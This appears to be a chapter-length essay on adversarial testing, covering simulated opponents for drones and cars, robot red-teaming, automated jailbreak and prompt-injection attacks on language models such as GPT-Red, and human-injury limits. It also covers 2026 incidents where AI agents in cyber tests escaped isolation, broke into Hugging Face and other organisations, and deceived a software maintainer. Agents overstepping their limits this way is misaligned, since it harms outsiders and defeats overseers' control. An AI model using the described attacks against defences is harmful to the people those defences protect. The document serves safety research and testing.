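A company can test how its driverless car responds when somebody steps out in front of it by using a simulated pedestrian, so nobody is hurt if the car makes a terrible decision. Testers can also use software for just the dangerous parts of an opponent, such as the body or the missile, while a person chooses the tactics. Software can choose the tactics too, but it may choose worse than a person would.

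### Real vehicles against simulated opponents

DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) developed software that lets a group of drones continue a mission after losing contact with their operators. In tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, which DARPA described in March 2019, up to six real drones worked with 24 virtual ones. They searched for targets protected by a simulated air-defence system in scenarios without GPS or normal communications.

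A mixed range of this kind repeats a loop:

1. Each real aircraft reports its position to the simulation.
2. The simulation works out which virtual radars would detect the aircraft and which virtual missiles would hit it.
3. The simulation sends the aircraft's software the readings and messages it would have received.
4. The software chooses a move, and the real aircraft flies it.

A drone that a virtual missile destroys can still fly home. A person can command the virtual missiles and fire them at will, so the range removes most of the danger but keeps a human opponent's freedom to choose. Wind, fuel and engine trouble are real, but the realism of the radars and missiles depends on their models. DARPA reported that the drones adapted to unexpected threats. Its announcement gave no failure rate, so the tests are weak evidence of how hard the drones would be to beat.

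### Virtual cars trained to cause crashes

Crashes are too rare for road testers to measure by driving around. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained virtual cars to create dangerous moments for a driverless car. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly on this task because nearly all the traffic it trains on is uneventful.

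The researchers first modelled ordinary drivers from recordings of real traffic. They then removed from the training data the moments when no manoeuvre by a nearby car could have mattered and joined up the rest, which made the data "dense" with dangerous moments. Finally, as in the earlier example of wet nights, they weighted each crash by how often its manoeuvres occur in ordinary traffic.

The researchers tested the method on a real car on two test tracks, feeding virtual traffic into its software, and claimed that it made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. By the rule of three, engineers need about 300 million crash-free miles to show that a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles. If the claimed speed-up applied in full, they would need between 3,000 and 300,000 miles. The car made real mistakes on the track, but the other cars were virtual, so the tests didn't reproduce a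 physical collision.

The speed-up applies to the average crash rate in ordinary traffic, *p*, not to the worst case, *w*. Virtual drivers modelled on real ones may cut in too closely, but they won't stand in front of the car for six minutes and punch its windows. The estimate also depends on the model of ordinary drivers being right, and running more simulated miles can't test whether it is.

### Shapes and scenes that defeat robots

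Robot arms can fail on objects their designers may not think to test, such as a slightly unusual bottle. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for such objects. It starts with a computer model of an object the robot handles well. A person, or an AI model that can interpret pictures, picks some points on the surface to move and others to keep fixed. The software then makes a batch of altered shapes, tests the robot on each one in simulation, keeps the shapes that caused the most failures, and alters those again.

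In simulation, the search cut the success rate of a grasping program by an average of 76 per cent across 22 household objects. When the researchers allowed only small changes to the shapes, the fall was still 58 per cent. They then 3D-printed four of the shapes they had found and gave them to real robot arms:

| Task | Success with the ordinary object | Success with the altered object | Trials with the altered object |
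|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a plug, first shape | 90% | 22.5% | 40 |
| Inserting a plug, second shape | 90% | 55% | 40 |
| Grasping a mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | 20 |
| Grasping a screwdriver | 90% | 35% | 20 |

The simulator had predicted 25 and 45 per cent for the two plugs, close to the real results. After further training in simulation on the altered plugs, the real arm inserted them 90 and 82.5 per cent of the time. But the physical trials tested each retrained program only on the ordinary plug and the altered shape it had practised on. The history of KataGo suggests that a new search against the retrained programs might well find new shapes that defeat them.

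*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for dangerous scenes to test *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The method first records where the arm moves and grasps during a normal task. It then places a hazard there, such as a knife, and checks that the robot could still do the task safely. If nothing goes wrong, it moves the hazard closer to the arm's path and tries again, up to ten times.

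In simulation, this produced the intended unsafe behaviour in 64.9 to 95.5 per cent of trials, depending on the model. The average fell to 66.1 per cent when the harm required two events in the right order. The least capable model was also the least dangerous, since a robot that often fails to reach the cup has fewer chances to pick up the knife lying on it. That model completed 76.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, while an improved version completed 97.1 per cent and was unsafe in 90.5 per cent of trials.

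The researchers also staged this kind of scene with a real arm, putting a knife on the object it had to pick up and cups in its way. They report unsafe behaviour in more than 80 per cent of trials, with ten trials per task. This confirms that the models also behave unsafely outside a simulator. It is weaker evidence for the value of the search, because a person who knows where the arm will go can put a knife there without running a search. Even in simulation, the starting scenes caused unsafe behaviour in 39 to 57 per cent of single trials before the software had moved anything.

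All the evidence on humanoid robots comes from simulation. In the preprint *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) tested filters that change a robot's movements to avoid collisions. They added obstacles, put random errors into the distances the filters received, or delayed the information. In the crowding test, four of the five filters avoided every collision when there were five obstacles. With 30 obstacles, the robot spent between 96 and 646 time steps in collision, depending on the filter, and the filter that was safest with 15 obstacles was no longer the safest.

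Three of the five filters collided less with 30 obstacles than with 15, so the chance placement of the obstacles probably affected the results. Despite the paper's title, the tests were scripted, because Ghosh and colleagues chose the numbers of obstacles and the sizes of the errors in advance and nothing responded to the robot. The four-legged robot that played against a person faced a much more inventive opponent.

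None of the attackers in these robot studies moved in reaction to the robot during a trial. The software in the first two studies adapted between trials, but an object such as a knife on a table can't move to mislead the robot during one.

### Language models that write and revise attacks

Attacks on language models consist mostly of text, which other language models can write. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how well software attackers and people could beat 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed set of attacks or against software that took no account of the defence.

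The automated attacks all repeat four steps: propose attacks, score the results, select the most promising, and use them to improve the next proposals. In what Nasr and colleagues call the search attack, one language model wrote new attacks after reading earlier attempts and the target's responses, and another rated each result from 1 to 10. The program kept a varied set of the best attempts and could query the target up to 800 times. A second version used reinforcement learning to update the attacking model itself. A third, which the researchers tried on only one defence, used the target's internal calculations to choose which words to change.

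| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist attacks | 100% |
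| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a separate detector | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 94% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model repeating a secret key | Bypassed every time |
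| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 89% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and the four detectors come from tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The defences faced different tasks and attacks, so the table is not a ranking. PIGuard did best among the detectors, partly because it also interfered with legitimate work. Gemini completed 74 per cent of ordinary tasks without a defence and 39 per cent with PIGuard.

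The same experiments show that a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. A standard attack template never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. The search attack succeeded on 75 per cent of the same tasks, typically after about 58 queries.

Nasr and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that defences based on extra instructions add no robustness. With Spotlighting, the search attack's success against GPT-5 Mini fell from 75 to 47 per cent, too large a drop over 80 tasks to be chance. They also left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text. In most of the chosen tasks, no attack on such a system could have worked, because the hostile text arrives too late to change the plan. These systems can handle fewer kinds of task, but they are an important exception to the general failure of defences.

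### The crowd against the search

To compare software attackers with people, the researchers ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an AI agent to find while it worked in a simulated office, and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. The researchers say in one place that the contest covered eight defences and in another that it covered five.

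People and the search attack were both tried on the same 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a particular model. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69 per cent of them. This is good evidence that a developer relying on the search attack alone would have missed weaknesses that people could find.

The comparison is much weaker evidence that one person is better than the software. The human figure combines the best efforts of up to several hundred people on each scenario, whereas the search ran once. If each run independently had a 69 per cent chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed 97 per cent of the time. The real gain would probably be smaller because some scenarios were harder than others, but Nasr and colleagues also expect repeated runs to help a lot.

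Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, roughly two scenarios more than the software, which succeeded in 69 per cent. The other two did worse than the software. The best person may have tried harder on some scenarios than on others.

Other conditions differed as well:

| | People | Search attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Chosen by each participant | Up to 800 queries per scenario |
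| Knowledge of the defence | Not told whether one was active | Received the detectors' scores, and in one MELON test the full design |
| Goal during the attack | Make the agent obey and still finish the user's task | Make the agent obey |
| Reward | Prizes for success and for short attacks | Higher scores from another model |

Most of these differences favoured the software. For example, knowing the design of MELON raised the search attack's success against one model from 76 to 95 per cent. For the main results, the researchers scored human attacks against the easier goal, but the participants had aimed for the harder one. The crowd therefore won because of its size and variety, despite having worse information.

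The contest's success rates per submission can't reliably settle the matter. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 23.8 per cent of the time with PromptGuard and 9.3 per cent without it, though adding a detector can hardly make a model easier to attack. The prize for the shortest attack encouraged people to keep submitting shorter versions of attacks that had already worked, which could inflate the rate for any scenario they had solved. On GPT-5 with the Protect AI detector, the rate rounds to zero, although the researchers also report that people defeated every challenge. Either there were too few successes to show after rounding, or the researchers defined success differently in the two results.

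### GPT-Red and the 2026 comparison

OpenAI's GPT-Red is a much stronger software attacker than the ones in the 2025 study. OpenAI started from its model GPT-5.5 and gave the attacker about as much training of this kind as its recent main models receive. According to *GPT-Red*, each round of training works like this:

1. The training program picks a task, a defending model, a harmful goal and a place for the attack, such as one search result or the body of an email.
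2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version, and automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules.
4. The defender carries out its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the task.
6. Both models adjust, and the next round begins.

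When OpenAI used a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. With several defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses, and attacks that beat one defender often failed against another.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against its older model GPT-5.1, using a copy of the scenarios from the late-2025 indirect prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in 2026. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and people in 13 per cent. The human figures in this result and the 2025 one probably measure different things, so the apparent complete reversal may not be real.

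In the original competition, participants together beat even the most robust model in 35 per cent of scenarios, so the same crowd is unlikely to have managed only 13 per cent against GPT-5.1. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote one attack without first trying it on the target. The 13 per cent therefore looks like the success rate of a typical human attack, while the 100 per cent in 2025 was a crowd's combined result. A fair test would give GPT-Red and a few hundred people the same target, information and time, and count the scenarios each side beat at least once.

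The 2026 result is still a large advance. If the scenario, the goal and the place for the hostile text are fixed, GPT-Red probably beats most skilled individuals. OpenAI warns that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try. GPT-Red has also been trained less on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several messages, and attacks hidden in images. OpenAI sensibly keeps the model private to stop criminals using it, but this makes the figures hard for outsiders to check.

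Human and software attackers are harder to compare on newer models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red then succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts against it on the competition's scenarios. Every human attack in the competition's collection also failed when OpenAI replayed it. But neither result shows how GPT-5.6 would fare against new human attackers who could see its responses.

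GPT-Red has also beaten a system in real use, an AI agent from Andon Labs running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation before attacking the live one. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, getting the agent to order something worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. One attack used false information to make a message appear to come from an administrator.

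Three goals on one machine are too few to give a useful failure rate, but they show that an attack developed in simulation can work outside it. The journalists who emptied the Wall Street Journal's machine had to practise on the live shop at its expense. GPT-Red made its failed attempts on a copy, so only the final attack affected the real business, although anyone whose order it cancelled was still a bystander.

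### What a simulator fixes in advance

A software attacker can search only the moves and physics its designers put into the simulator. Zhang and colleagues' program could slide a knife across a horizontal surface, but people chose the knife and its orientation. GPT-Red could rewrite one search result or a few unprotected files, but it couldn't phone the user and pretend to be from the bank. More computing power lets such a program search these options more thoroughly but doesn't add new ones.

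The simulated physics can be wrong as well as incomplete. Goel and colleagues warn that their simulator only approximates friction and contact, and that their good results with plugs may not carry over to other tasks. An attacking program may therefore find a shape that defeats the simulated robot but not the real one. Scoring rules can cause a similar problem. Against the StruQ defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker of Nasr and colleagues got high scores by repeating the same words many times, which showed almost nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

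Engineers can catch false alarms of this kind fairly easily by printing the shape or rerunning the attack on the real system. Omissions from the simulator are harder to catch. If the guard robot's simulator contains no trolleys, the software will never push one, and the robot's clean record will look the same as that of a robot that can cope with trolleys. Somebody has to notice the trolley first, perhaps a live adversary in a real yard. The engineers can then add it to the simulator and let the software try thousands of ways to hide behind it.

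## Injury and damage in live tests, and how they are limited

An adversary in a real yard may think to use a trolley that the simulator doesn't include, but the robot may also run over her foot. She has agreed to the test and can leave it, a choice that bystanders don't have. Prisoners are less free to refuse or leave, which is one reason research rules give them extra protection.

### How hard a robot may press on a person

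Before a factory lets people work within reach of a moving robot arm, someone has to set a limit on how hard the arm may touch them. To help set this limit, researchers at the University of Mainz in Germany pressed a blunt metal probe, 1.4 centimetres square, against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adult volunteers. They raised the pressure until the volunteer reported that it was starting to hurt.

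The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) used the results in ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It set each pressure limit at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds recorded at that point on the body, so a robot pressing as hard as the specification allows would cause most of the volunteers some pain. The limits range from 110 newtons per square centimetre at the temple to 300 at the tip of the forefinger.

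The specification also limits the total force, based on a review of earlier injury research. A robot may trap a hand or press on a chest with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. For a brief blow, the limit doubles to 280 newtons. Designers are supposed to prevent blows to the head altogether.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, designers treat the body part as a spring. The energy of the collision, ½*μv*², goes into compressing the spring, which stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

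*v* = *F* / √(*μk*).

*F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *μ* combines the masses of the person's body part and the robot's moving part (1/*μ* = 1/*m*<sub>H</sub> + 1/*m*<sub>R</sub>). Suppose the robot's moving part has an effective mass of 10 kilograms. The specification gives a hand a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, so the robot may hit it at up to 1.36 metres per second. The chest is softer, at 25 newtons per millimetre, but its mass is 40 kilograms, so it moves out of the way less easily and its limit is 0.63 metres per second.

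These figures suit a worker who accidentally gets in the arm's way, but an adversary may run at the machine, which raises *v*, the speed at which the two approach each other. In the touchdown game against the four-legged robot, the person's peak speed averaged 2.14 metres per second against the filtered attacker. Someone who ran chest-first at that speed into a motionless 10-kilogram machine would exceed the limit more than threefold, and limiting the robot's speed would not help. The limits are also a poor guide for the five-year-olds who kicked the robot in Osaka, because the Mainz volunteers were adults.

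In 2025, ISO added the contact limits to its main standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2. The new text refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, since an arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a knife.

### Distress among people who attack AI models

People who attack language models for a living don't risk physical injury, but they may spend the day getting a chatbot to describe child abuse or encourage suicide. Sinha and colleagues compared them with content moderators. The comparison is worrying because in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

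In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming may be worse than content moderation for the people who do it, because they have to imagine harmful requests, often in the voice of someone who would make them, rather than judge what strangers have posted. Red-teamers also see the worst material when they succeed. Pendse and colleagues recommend borrowing habits from other jobs, such as the routines actors use to step out of a disturbing role.

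Few studies have measured testers' well-being directly, and their results are less gloomy. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) reports on 324 people whom Anthropic paid to attack language models. Those who answered a survey about their well-being mostly reported positive feelings. But they were crowdworkers who could pick topics they could tolerate and stop whenever they liked, so anyone the work upset had probably left before the survey. An employee with a quota of attacks on one unpleasant subject can't do either, and nobody seems to have followed a large group of such employees for years. Until somebody does, employers would be wise to let testers refuse a topic. They would lose little, because a tester who wanted to refuse would have done those attacks badly.

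### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not acting as an adversary and had not agreed to take part in a test. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, while travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, switching several times in between. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would keep walking into the car's lane.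 It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second at that point, because false alarms might otherwise have made it brake hard unnecessarily. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. By the time it ended, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

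The delay mattered because the car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 *g* on that road, which would stop it from 43 miles per hour in about 21 metres if the brakes took full effect at once. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

According to the investigators, Uber's software could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. An engineer could have discovered this flaw by pulling a dummy with a bicycle across a closed track. The investigators' account is slightly more favourable to Uber than that of Fortune (2019), which reported that the company had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

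Uber's main safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risk and supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs.

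The emphasis on the operator is a bit generous to Uber. People who watch a machine that rarely needs them tend to stop paying attention, and Uber could have foreseen this. Yet it had removed the second operator from its cars, rarely checked the videos of the remaining one, and switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The X-62A's testers also relied on people aboard, but they used two pilots and worked up to the most dangerous manoeuvres in stages.

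After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, monitored operators' attention in real time, and turned Volvo's automatic braking back on. It also changed its own software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision is certain. The investigators recommended that federal regulators require developers to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. They also recommended that Arizona require an application showing how the developer would deal with inattentive operators.

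### AI agents that reached outside systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each reported that AI agents had attacked outsiders during cybersecurity tests. The agents being tested were supposed to break into simulated targets by any method they could find, as an adversary would. The testers had also switched off some of the protections that customers' versions have, to measure the most the models could do.

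OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that should have had no internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Others took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

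Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It disclosed the incident on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security team received its own alert on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

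Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not understand how serious the earlier signs were. They had the affected service rebuilt and the tests resumed.

The test made misbehaviour by the agents more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on this test. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably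 too optimistic, because an incident is easier to detect after it has been studied.

OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test environments and now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to stop or report that a task is impossible, instead of looking for increasingly drastic ways to finish it.

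Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

The first organisation happened to share its name with the fictional target. Claude obtained its credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The second was a security company whose scanner ran a harmful software package that Claude had put online. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. The third lost control of an internet-facing application after Claude had scanned about 9,000 other targets.

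Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained in a letter that the earliest incident, in April, had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic might never have found it without OpenAI's disclosure. The company deserves credit for looking, but the criticism seems fair because the affected organisations had been exposed all that time.

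Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a review of 1,000 random runs would have had a 4 per cent chance of including any of them. A developer testing at this scale therefore has to search all its records or, better, watch the runs as they happen.

UK AISI's case differed because the institute had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent deceptive messages to other people.

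The institute has found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only someone's vigilance prevented it. The maintainer and the recipients of the messages were part of a test without knowing it. The institute has notified the affected users of GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and helped GitHub remove what the agents left behind.

Excluding Sol's run, agents took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent). The true rate in similar tests could be quite different, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. A mistake in the set-up also led some agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, though others misbehaved when they had everything they needed.

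The three cases compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Left open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Outsiders affected | Hugging Face and a customer of Modal | Three organisations | A software maintainer, other individuals and GitHub |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | UK AISI's security team |
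| Main changes | Stronger isolation, monitoring of reasoning, rules for pausing | Added controls, real-time detection, new tests before release | Limits on internet access, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. A misconfigured connection can't explain why one model kept attacking a company after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic has also admitted that its pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour this serious. It has added a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will stop.

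Reuters reported that Anthropic paused outside tests of unreleased models for several weeks and had resumed them by 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers the company's own incidents and the British one, in which Anthropic had no control over the connection.

Clearer instructions might have prevented some of this. UK AISI had told its agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet, as OpenAI pointed out in its own account. But instructions are a weak barrier in a test of what a model does when it ignores them. The institute's main remedy is better because it does not rely on the agent's cooperation. Its cybersecurity tests will now allow only particular connections, and testers will have to justify any internet access.

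### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants hold mock armed attacks called *force-on-force* exercises. A team of attackers tries to reach and "destroy" equipment that keeps a reactor's fuel safe, and the plant's guards try to stop them, so safety measures have to protect people from one another as well as from the test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, introduced its present programme in 2004 and tests each operating plant at least once every three years.

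Both sides carry weapons that fire blanks and laser beams, and wear sensors that register hits, much as soldiers do at Fort Irwin. Controllers follow them around, enforce the safety rules and decide outcomes the lasers can't register, such as whether a simulated explosive has opened a door. The attackers' numbers and weapons must stay within a threat the NRC has defined in advance, so a plant can pass without showing it could stop a larger force.

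Plant staff know about the exercise in advance. Real attackers could strike during the mock attack, so the plant needs a second group of guards with live ammunition who know who is only pretending. In a surprise exercise, a guard could shoot a mock attacker. However, advance notice also gives the guards time to prepare.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2003 that the earlier exercises had given the guards too many advantages. *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* reported that plants had added guards and barriers beforehand, that the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and that some of the weapons were rubber guns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then brought in a trained attack team and laser equipment and gave plants less notice. In 2006, the GAO credited the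 NRC with several improvements.

The nuclear industry chose the security company Wackenhut to run the new team, although Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants. Wackenhut therefore had a reason to avoid embarrassing its own guards. The Defense Science Board had warned about this kind of dependence in red teams.

Participants can also tamper with the equipment. In 2003, guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, did suspiciously well in a series of exercises. The Department of Energy's Inspector General (2004) reported in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* that two guards had seen computer simulations of the attacks beforehand. Guards also described older tricks, such as putting the batteries in their laser sensors backwards or covering the sensors with tape or mud so that hits would not register.

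Only some of this lost realism is necessary for safety. Nobody can make a guard fear a laser as much as a bullet. But the guards under test don't need to know the hour of the exercise, even if the guards with live ammunition do, and neither group needs to know the attackers' route. Keeping these details secret puts nobody in danger, provided the controllers can stop the exercise at once.

### What each safeguard can hide

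Any safeguard that changes the conditions of a test may also remove the conditions in which the machine fails:

| Safeguard | How it limits harm | Failure it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Leaves room to avoid a collision | Bad decisions at close range, where a person can fill the camera's view or get behind the machine |
| Slower speed | Reduces the force of a collision and leaves more time to react | Reactions that are too late at working speed |
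| Padding | Spreads the force over a larger area | Sharp edges, trapped fingers, and failure to recognise a person without padding |
| Stop signals | Let a person or a monitor end a dangerous run | What the machine would have done next, and harm from the stop itself |
| Isolation | Keeps damage away from outsiders | Failures that need a real network or a real crowd, and escape routes the testers don't know about |
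| Stand-in targets | Let the machine attack or hit something of no value | Failure to tell a stand-in from a real person or company |

Testing a robot at reduced speed can hide collisions that would happen in normal use. Suppose a robot takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 0.75 metres before stopping if it starts at 1 metre per second, and 2 metres if it starts at 2 metres per second. If an adversary jumps out 1 metre ahead, the robot stops 0.25 metres short of her in the slow test but hits her at the normal, faster speed. Testers can partly correct for this by measuring the reaction time, which doesn't depend on the robot's speed, and calculating the stopping distance at normal speed.

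A stop can be harmful too. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds. The water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the arm's software accounted for the liquid's movement, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. A tester who measured only stopping time would have chosen the faster stop, which could scald somebody if the water were hot.

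Tsai and colleagues want any case where a person has to stop the machine recorded as a rescue, not as evidence that the machine prevented the accident. Otherwise, a company could report a perfect safety record for a machine that its staff have to stop every day. An attentive operator in Tempe might have saved Herzberg's life, but under this rule Uber would still have needed to record that its car had failed.

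Isolation has to be tested separately, because its failure can harm people outside the experiment. OpenAI now plans to have its models continuously attack the boundaries of its own test environments. Such tests should place a harmless target outside the boundary, so that an agent that gets out doesn't immediately reach somebody else's server.

### A test arena for household robots

For household robots, it is an open question whether tests should physically stage dangerous situations at all. Tsai and colleagues propose a "safety arena", a controlled imitation of a home where robots from different developers would face hazards in an annual competition. They worry about situations that an ordinary test would miss. For example, a robot asked to move a lamp might pull a glass pitcher off the table without touching it, because the lamp's cord has caught on the pitcher's handle.

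The proposal begins with simulations based on realistic household tasks and reports of past failures. Software would vary the temperature, friction, people and earlier events, and concentrate on the variations that come closest to causing harm. Organisers would then stage some of those in the arena with harmless substitutes, such as cold water for hot coffee, washable paint for poison, and a padded moving obstacle for a person who steps into the robot's path. The researchers also want stop procedures agreed in advance and an independent person who can intervene in an emergency.

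A cautious critic could accept the simulated trials in this plan but reject the live ones. A simulator can drop a kettle on a virtual child 10,000 times without hurting anyone. The arena would repeat only a few of those trials, at much greater expense, and each would carry some risk to the staff. If the simulation shows that the robot is dangerous, the developer should fix it before anyone stands near it.

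That last point settles what to do with robots that fail in simulation, but it is much less convincing for robots that pass, because the simulated physics may be wrong. The simulator may also give the robot information that no camera could provide. For example, a simulator can record that a glass is hot, but a real robot may see no difference between a hot glass and a cold one, and could give the hot one to a child. A physical trial with a warm glass and a padded dummy would reveal the mistake without burning anyone.

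Substitutes work best when they preserve what causes the failure. Cold water moves much like coffee, so it is a good test of spilling. A padded obstacle is a good test of whether the robot stops in time, but a poor test of whether it recognises a crawling baby. Tsai and colleagues warn against presenting measurements of force or spilled water as direct evidence about injury, and even the Mainz pain thresholds apply only to healthy adults touched in particular places. For electric shocks, fire or a heavy fall onto a person, no substitute is both safe and realistic enough, so testers should use only simulation and crash dummies.

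The arena has not been built, and the proposal includes no experiments, so nobody knows how many failures the arena would reveal that simulation misses. Developers could also tune their systems just to pass the competition. Keeping some combinations of hazards secret, as the researchers suggest for individual tests, would make that harder.

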